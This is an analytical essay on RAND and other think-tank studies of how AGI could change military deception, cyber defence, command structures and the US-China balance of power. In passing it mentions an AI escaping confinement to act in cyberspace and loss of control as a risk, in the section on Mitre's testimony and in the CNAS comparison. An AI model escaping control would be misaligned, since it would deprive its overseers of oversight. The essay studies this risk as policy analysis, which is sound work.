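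Burdette and colleagues expect AGI to make military forces easier to hide. They describe "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deception continuously across a whole force. Such a system could send decoys and real launchers along similar routes, time movements for gaps in satellite coverage and fill the airwaves with false radio traffic. It could also occasionally reveal a real unit to make the fakes more believable. The Allies did much of this by hand before D-Day, including inventing whole armies, but success often depended on a few talented amateurs.

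One of the seven researchers, Edward Geist, had been making the argument for years. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) wrote that technologies of misdirection were winning. A War on the Rocks article that used the phrase "fog of war machines" gave one reason. Software that detects faked signals has to learn from genuine ones, so an army can plant signs of fakery in its genuine radio traffic, and the enemy's detector will learn to treat those signs as normal. RAND also lists a paper by Geist called *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. The 2026 study therefore develops his earlier work and does not independently confirm it.

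Part of the case is that combining data from many sensors into one picture of the battlefield is what computer scientists call an NP-hard problem. If a widely believed conjecture is true, any method that solves every case of such a problem exactly will need explosively more time as the cases get larger. ScienceBlog's account concludes that no amount of processing power guarantees an answer fast enough to matter.

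The claim in that sentence depends mostly on the word "guarantees." NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and ordinary cases can be easy. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, yet researchers have solved an example with 85,900 stops exactly, and delivery companies routinely use good routes that may not be the shortest. Radar operators have tracked many aircraft at once for decades with approximate methods. A commander needs a picture accurate enough to aim with, and NP-hardness does not rule that out.

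An enemy would try to create the hard cases, however. It would have to build them out of real trucks, inflatable tanks and radio transmitters, and working out which arrangement would most confuse the other side is itself a difficult planning problem. The side searching can also change the problem by adding a new kind of sensor. Computational hardness alone therefore gives little reason to expect hiding to beat finding.

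The researchers also argue, much more convincingly, that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. Suppose an army hides 10 missile launchers among 90 decoys. If the decoys look exactly like launchers to every sensor, each object has a 10 per cent chance of being real, and no amount of computing will improve that estimate.

If one side hides 10 launchers among 90 decoys, a sensor that recognises 90 per cent of launchers and mistakes 10 per cent of decoys for them will flag 18 objects, half of them launchers. Adding a second sensor with the same accuracy, whose errors are unrelated to the first's, cuts the list to about nine objects, eight of them launchers. To bring the share of launchers back down to half, the hiding side would need 810 decoys, nine times as many, or decoys that fool both sensors in the same way.

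So the outcome depends on what decoys cost compared with sensors and missiles, and on what the military is hiding. A truck-mounted launcher in a forest is cheap to imitate, but a convincing fake aircraft carrier would be expensive because it would have to be enormous, move at 30 knots and leave a wake. Burdette and colleagues are probably right about small mobile forces on land, but their case is weaker for large ships.

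China's armed forces are already preparing for this contest. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes troops learning to alter how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed poisoned data to an opponent. They also practise spotting when their own machines are wrong. Drawing on lessons from Ukraine, New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) lists commercial sensors and networks among six technologies that both help and hinder deception, since almost anyone can now buy a view of the battlefield.

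### Headquarters and the front

Burdette and colleagues think mission command, in which senior leaders set the aim and local units decide how to achieve it, will survive AI. They expect neither of the extremes AI could make possible: a single brilliant system at headquarters directing every unit, or swarms making all their own decisions.

Their reason is that brainpower was never the main constraint. A drone unit on the coast may see that an enemy ship has turned round, while headquarters knows from an intercepted message that a second fleet is on its way. Better AI helps each of them reason about what it knows, but they still have to share that information, and an enemy will jam the link between them. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* similarly argues that China's plans to disrupt American networks with cyber, electronic and long-range attacks leave large central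 staffs exposed. It recommends smaller staffs supported by AI, which it says can cut the time for some decisions from days to minutes.

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* offers a second reason, based on research into organisations. More information improves people's decisions up to a point, then makes them worse, so headquarters should avoid sending everyone everything. This argument supports mission command today but may not hold in future, because software that can process every report removes much of the overload.

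The argument from broken links is stronger, but it too is conditional, because communications might hold up against a weak enemy. A commander with AI could then direct individual squads and would be tempted to. Where links do fail, a model aboard a drone may make the local decisions. Mission command relies on commanders trusting their subordinates' judgement, so officers will have to decide how far to extend that trust to software, including when it may fire.

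### Better code against faster attackers

Burdette and colleagues are most optimistic about cyber defence. An attacker today needs to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect every line. AI could reverse this advantage by writing software that has far fewer flaws from the start.

Defence wins in the long run only if AI removes flaws faster than it helps attackers find those that remain. Suppose a network has 1,000 usable flaws and an attacker has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding each. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is above 99 per cent. If better code cuts the flaws to 10, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. But if it cuts them only to 100 while AI makes the attacker ten times as good at finding each flaw, the chance is again above 99 per cent. An enemy who takes control of the AI that guards a network may also gain access to everything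 it protects.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a CNAS report, gives reasons to expect the opposite result. The best AI is expensive to run, so a defender may be unable to afford it across a whole network, while an attacker can concentrate it on one part. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), also published by RAND, Sulmeyer expects AI to ease the shortage of human experts, which is the main reason past cyberattacks have not achieved strategic results. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that successful defence does not discourage attackers in cyber conflict. They can try again, and AI makes each attempt cheaper.

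Attackers were gaining in autumn 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre also said that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Those victims needed to install software fixes that were already available.

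The UK AI Security Institute's tests are more worrying for defenders. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), it reported that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network in every completed run, even though the network was hardened following good practice and had no deliberately planted way in. A real military network would be harder to break into, because the simulated one had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

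Neither result refutes a forecast about the next 10 to 20 years. A model that can break into a hardened network can also help the network's owner find what to repair. But defenders are vulnerable if attackers get the new models before the old code is fixed. Armed forces may remain vulnerable longer than most, because they keep ships and radars for decades and have to test any change to the software that runs them.

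### Which states would gain

The move towards mass probably favours China, which has the world's largest manufacturing sector and makes most small commercial drones. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese drones would have to cross less than 200 kilometres of water, while American aircraft based on Guam would have to fly about 2,700 kilometres, too far for the cheapest models. But Taiwan could also use cheap drones to defend its own coast.

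Better deception helps whichever side is trying to hide its forces. That could be Taiwan, hiding its truck-mounted anti-ship missiles from China, or China, hiding its own mobile missiles from American forces. The United States probably has the most to lose, since its way of fighting is built around locating targets from far away and hitting them precisely.

Mission command suits the United States and its allies, which have taught it for decades. China's Communist Party keeps tight political control over its officers, so it delegates less readily, though it might be more comfortable delegating to software it has approved than to junior officers. In cyber conflict, the long-run advantage would go to countries that can afford to replace old systems. Until they do, a state like North Korea, which launches many cyberattacks and has few networks of its own to defend, stands to benefit.

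On this reading, two of the four changes work against the way the United States now fights, though it could offset much of that by fighting differently. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses the example of autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks that keep the Pentagon from transforming as quickly as it wants. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, likewise attributes the American problem to institutions rather than technology. He argues that scarcity pushes adversaries towards choices that make their weapons deadlier in practice than those the West buys with far more money.

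### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's largest attempt to change its institutions for this purpose is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, announced in a speech at Quantico on 30 September 2026. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command and would work on autonomous and robotic capabilities across all the services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Hegseth promised "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’ In Warfare*).

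Congress still has to approve the command. Each service will also set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). An internal memo two months after the speech set near-term deadlines, with the aim of starting operations by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If the Pentagon keeps to that date, creating the headquarters will have taken a year, and any changes it makes to how forces fight will come after that.

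A separate command could give drone specialists the standing that American naval aviators gained between the world wars and their British counterparts lacked. But combatant commands normally use forces that the services recruit, train and equip. Unless Congress lets the new command buy its own equipment, as Special Operations Command can, the Air Force will still decide whether to buy one more crewed fighter or several drones. Many of the officers making that decision will have flown fighters and may favor them.

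## Responses to the framework and rival accounts of who gains power

According to SMA, Mitre stressed in his June 2025 talk that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. A government therefore has to check every policy, even the one that systemic shifts most obviously call for, faster adoption of AI by the US military, against all five problems.

Halving the time the Pentagon needs to deploy a new AI model in logistics, intelligence and combat units would help with systemic shifts, provided it adopts AI for the right jobs. Faster adoption would do little good if the Pentagon mostly bought better targeting software while cheap decoys were making forces easier to hide than to find.

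The effect on wonder weapons is mixed. Thousands of operators experimenting with AI are more likely to find a decisive use before a rival does, but more people then know about it and spies have more places to steal it from. Amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons gain nothing directly, but they may benefit if large military orders speed up the development of models that companies later sell to everyone.

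Artificial entities become more dangerous if the Pentagon tests less to save time. Mitre's Senate testimony described an AI that has to escape confinement before it can act in cyberspace. An AI that already runs on military networks would face fewer barriers.

Instability depends on how Beijing perceives the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Chinese intelligence can count contracts and exercises more easily than it can tell whether the software works, so it may overestimate how much the American military has gained. A Chinese leader who expects the military balance to be worse for China in five years may then prefer to fight over Taiwan now. Slow adoption by the Pentagon could also tempt that leader to fight, though for a different reason.

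Much of this depends on what the Pentagon adopts first. Using AI for aircraft maintenance, supply and repairs to the Pentagon's own code would bring a good part of the benefit without alarming Beijing much, and its use in weapons could wait until testing caught up. Jackson (2026) similarly argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse.

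### Writers who borrow the five problems

Published criticism of the five problems themselves is scarce. Most outside writers who cite Mitre and Predd use their work to support other arguments. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses their paper, together with *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, as a source of examples of technology that could give one state a decisive advantage. Mitre and Predd treat such a technology as one possibility among five, though a reader who knew their work only from this citation might think they predicted it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites them in arguing that loosening AI rules for the sake of national security would make the dangers of AGI worse.

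*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also cites the paper but groups the dangers into competition between states, terrorism and loss of control. Wonder weapons and systemic shifts would both fall under competition between states, so this grouping doesn't make the distinction that matters most to Mitre's argument about adoption.

The lack of criticism does not mean that the framework has survived scrutiny. Without probabilities or dates, it gives a critic little to refute.

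*Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (Chase and Marcellino, 2025), also from RAND, is the fullest application of the framework. It examines the reasons each of the five problems gives Washington and Beijing to fight, compete or work together. Chase and Marcellino expect AGI to heighten tension, citing a reshaped balance of power and wonder weapons. But they also identify dangers that neither country can manage alone, such as rogue actors with new weapons of mass destruction or autonomous agents that set off a crisis.

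On this account, a shift in power is one of the issues that divide the two countries. Both are safer if a terrorist fails to make a virus, but relative power is a fixed sum, so someone else loses whatever share China gains. The two governments could still cooperate in limited ways, since each would benefit from knowing that the other was not about to gain a large lead, and both have reason to fear mass unemployment at home.

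Chase and Marcellino conclude that some cooperation would probably leave both sides better off, but that it will take "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort" (quoted by RAND). According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, they suggest expert working groups, small confidence-building measures and "Track 1.5" dialogues, in which officials and outside experts meet. These modest steps are better suited to addressing the shared dangers than the contest for power.

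### Would a faster race be safer?

The collection that Mitre and Predd co-edited in September 2025 contains a dispute about the speed of the AGI race. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when no state knows how close its rivals are or what they intend. Governments have ways to manage the risk of miscalculation, but the longer the uncertainty lasts, the more chances they have to get it wrong. In her view, a faster and more transparent race would shorten that period and give everyone similar expectations. She also thinks AGI could help states predict one another's behaviour, because she sees it more as "cognitive infrastructure" than as a weapon.

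Miles Brundage makes the strongest case against her. He argues that companies and countries in a close race cut corners on safety and security, as he says the commercial sector already does, and that the consequences grow as models become more powerful. He expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer-based work by 2027, which leaves little time to write careful rules. He also warns that a state that thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first".

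Kreps worries mostly about how long the danger lasts and Brundage about how intense it is, and the two trade off. For example, if each of ten ambiguous years carried a 2 per cent risk of war, the total risk would be about 18 per cent. Cutting the ten years to three by racing would reduce the total only if the yearly risk stayed below about 6.5 per cent. Racing could therefore make each year up to three times as dangerous and still be safer overall, but nobody knows how much it would raise the yearly risk.

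Kreps's argument also holds only if the race is transparent, but a company or government that expects a large prize for being first has good reason to hide its progress. If power depends on adoption, the uncertainty would continue after AGI arrives, because each side would spend years guessing how well the other was using it. Brundage makes the stronger argument about the risks from a shift in power.

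James Fearon thinks both the hopes and the fears about AGI are exaggerated when it comes to nuclear powers. To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker's AGI would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon on the first attempt, without having tested the plan. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or deliver a bomb by some other route. Even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military lead therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

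If Fearon is right, a systemic shift would change how much influence the United States and China have over everyone else, but each could still destroy the other. This change in influence could still decide the future of Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. Fearon himself suggests that power would go to individuals and small groups, who could use AGI to make weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself.

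### Two moonshots

Leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether Fearon is right. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that a state might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. RAND's crisis games give a limited view of how such beliefs work.

In the Two Moonshots scenario, players learn from American intelligence that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then reports that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support. Predd and colleagues ran this scenario six times. Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach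 an understanding with it.

Most of RAND's players were guessing about whether an AGI breakthrough would bring a lasting first-mover advantage, the question that mattered most to their advice. They asked for a way to find out quickly, but no such test exists. Part of the disagreement came from different definitions of AGI, which affected how much time people thought they had.

The evidence is thin. Girven reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in two-hour sessions. That is 13 or 14 people a session, so six runs would have involved about 80 people. The games also cannot show whether players' views of AGI shaped their policies or the reverse, because a hawkish player may adopt whatever view of AGI justifies a hawkish policy. But the result fits common sense, and it suggests that advisers who see AGI as a wonder weapon would give a president different advice in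 a crisis from advisers who see it as a slow shift in power.

### From rivalry to joint conditions

RAND's later strategy papers examine possible ways out of the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma. With invented numbers, each country gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage each other. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Sabotage gives a country one point more whatever its rival does, so both choose it and get 1 each.

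Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because, in the textbook version, patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate later. An AGI race may differ because a player who expects to win outright need not fear retaliation in later rounds.

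Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when he adds risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse or an AI that escapes control. If any sabotage costs both countries 2 points in the invented example, sabotaging a cooperative rival brings only 2 points, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. But a country that expects sabotage still does better by sabotaging too, which brings −1 rather than the −2 from cooperating. Mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage are now both stable, and which one the countries reach depends on whether they trust each other. Diplomacy has a much better chance here than in a prisoner's dilemma, but suspicion on one side is enough to prevent cooperation.

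Another RAND model, which weighs the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks, suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until some means of coordination exists. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) respond in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* by proposing that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster along the way and keeping its long-term options open, rather than on winning the race or slowing it.

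*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, which Predd and colleagues published almost three months before Root's paper, held that a good outcome requires both human agency and international stability. Governments that fear attack will hand decisions to machines to save time, so agency depends on stability. Stability also depends on agency, because leaders who no longer control their own AI cannot keep a promise about how it will behave.

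Mitre's argument to the Senate gave American officials a way to check an American strategy, whereas the joint conditions apply to China as well. The paper says both countries share an interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, which published a Chinese version within weeks, singled out that passage as a limited but meaningful basis for cooperation. One university centre's favourable response is not Chinese policy, and the shared interest is so general that both countries could hold it and still disagree about who governs Taiwan.

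### The CNAS account

Some work considers who gains power without starting from RAND's list. Pruet and colleagues, in their OpenAI paper, argue from history that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic change have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons. The marine chronometer let ships work out their longitude, so European navies could threaten countries that had been out of reach. Steamships and quinine let European armies travel up tropical rivers. The paper also cites the stirrup's effect on medieval society, which historians have disputed for decades. The chronometer and the steamship support Mitre's view that wide use matters, but in both cases one group of countries kept the benefits for a century.

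CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, is the most developed separate account. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and uses what he calls informed speculation to work out how it would affect the United States and China. He argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI can do at a lower cost than the alternatives. In some cases, a state might fail to convert AGI's capability into power at all.

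He proposes five mechanisms, which overlap only partly with the five problems.

| Mechanism in the CNAS report | Closest problem on RAND's list |
|---|---|
| Faster growth and greater productive capacity | Systemic shifts |
| Influence over the global information environment | Systemic shifts |
| New military capabilities | Wonder weapons or systemic shifts |
| Large-scale misalignment or loss of control | Artificial entities |
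| Downstream political effects | Systemic shifts, and sometimes instability |

Stokes in effect divides RAND's second problem into parts. This is more useful for understanding how power moves, because "systemic shifts" covers everything from tax revenue to drone swarms. He also argues that loss of control can change the balance of power between countries. For example, an AI accident that shut down one country's power grid would weaken it against its rival. RAND lists loss of control and systemic shifts as separate problems, so a reader could miss this connection. However, Stokes's scheme has no separate mechanism for weapons in the hands of amateurs.

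He divides his analysis of instability into four successive phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one alone has it, and both have it. He admits that the phases may blur if nobody can tell when AGI arrives. A government might then not know whether it was in the phase that calls for restraint or the one that calls for urgent action.

Two of his recommendations are in tension. He advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense if the second country to get AGI can still catch up. He also wants an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI at all. Intervention would be worth the risk mainly if being second were disastrous, and his own argument about conversion gives reasons to doubt that. He also recommends talks with China, which is timely because the two countries'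 leaders agreed in May 2026 to set up a channel on AI.

Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. If adoption decides who gains power, a country that focuses on putting ordinary AI to use may have the better strategy.

CNAS and RAND agree that invention is not enough, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they share a collaborator. Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's head of policy, has written about AI with both Mitre of RAND and Stokes of CNAS. Neither Mitre's testimony nor the CNAS report rests on new data about how fast states adopt AI.

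### What 350 specialists expect by 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* on 30 July 2026. Brandt, Segal and colleagues surveyed more than 350 foreign policy leaders from around the world with knowledge of AI, security, law and related fields. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how concentrated the ability to produce frontier AI would be in 2035, and how coherent its governance would be.

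Respondents largely agreed on governance, where more than 80 per cent gave a score below 50 and the average was 32. They were divided on how many actors would be able to build frontier models. About 46 per cent expected only two or three, and 54 per cent expected dozens of states and other actors. Only 10 per cent chose a score between 40 and 60 on this question.

The 54 per cent is not firm evidence of a majority view, because even a random sample of 350 people would have a margin of error of about five points either way, and CFR chose people for their expertise. The gap in the middle is more informative, since an average of all the answers would describe a world that hardly anyone expects. CFR suggests that respondents may disagree about whether larger models will keep getting better, or may mean different things by "diffusion".

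Respondents also judged which events would change their estimates. More than 60 per cent said that nationalising a frontier laboratory would concentrate capability, as would a serious accident, and more than 65 per cent said that a major open-source release would spread it. Over 70 per cent thought a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, which is close to true by definition. More strikingly, 43 per cent expected a treaty to concentrate capability, perhaps because they were thinking of the agreements that limited which countries could have nuclear weapons.

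The survey is less relevant to Mitre's claim than its title suggests, because CFR asked who would be able to *produce* frontier AI. If two companies build all the best models and sell them everywhere, capability is concentrated, but the countries that use the models well may still gain the most. Nobody seems to have asked a comparable group which countries would gain the most from using AI.

### Companies and smaller states

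Adam Segal, who co-wrote the survey, raises a harder problem for a framework built on "instruments of national power", a phrase that assumes the nation holds the instruments. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal notes that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The figures cover different years and leave out military research, but a ratio of 33 to one is too large for that to matter much.

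Segal thinks the leading companies could set technical standards before governments do, and could cut a weaker state off from models or computing power in a tax dispute. They also understand their systems better than any regulator does. He writes that if one of them built superintelligence, it could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power.

RAND can reasonably reply that its work already considers companies. Mitre opened his testimony with a company's announcement and said that "nations and corporations" are racing. The Two Moonshots players spent much of their time on how to deal with a company. In the September 2025 collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of states and firms that would agree on standards to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Governments can also withhold the electricity, building permits and chips that companies need.

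That reply works for the United States, within limits. Washington can stop a company more easily than it can make one cooperate, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. The reply works much less well for a country with no jurisdiction over the company. If the tax office of a small African state runs on an American model and the supplier withdraws it, the government can do little except complain.

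The framework's other gap is the position of such countries. Its five problems concern American security, and Mitre mentioned allied militaries only in passing. But the framework can be extended to them, because if adoption matters more than invention, a country can gain from AGI without building it. According to Segal, India, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states and the European Union hope to do this, while also trying to secure an advantage in some part of the supply chain.

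He doubts it will work. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters and China had 15 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for everyone else. If models continue to need vast amounts of energy and capital, and AI begins to improve itself, the followers may never catch up.

There are two reasons to doubt this bleak view. First, a country that can pay for the computing power can run open-weight models, which no supplier can switch off. Second, some smaller states control parts of the AI supply chain that the great powers cannot yet replace. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwan makes most of the world's leading processors. Both have far more influence over AI than their size would suggest, though the United States has already pressed the Dutch government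 into restricting what ASML sells to China.
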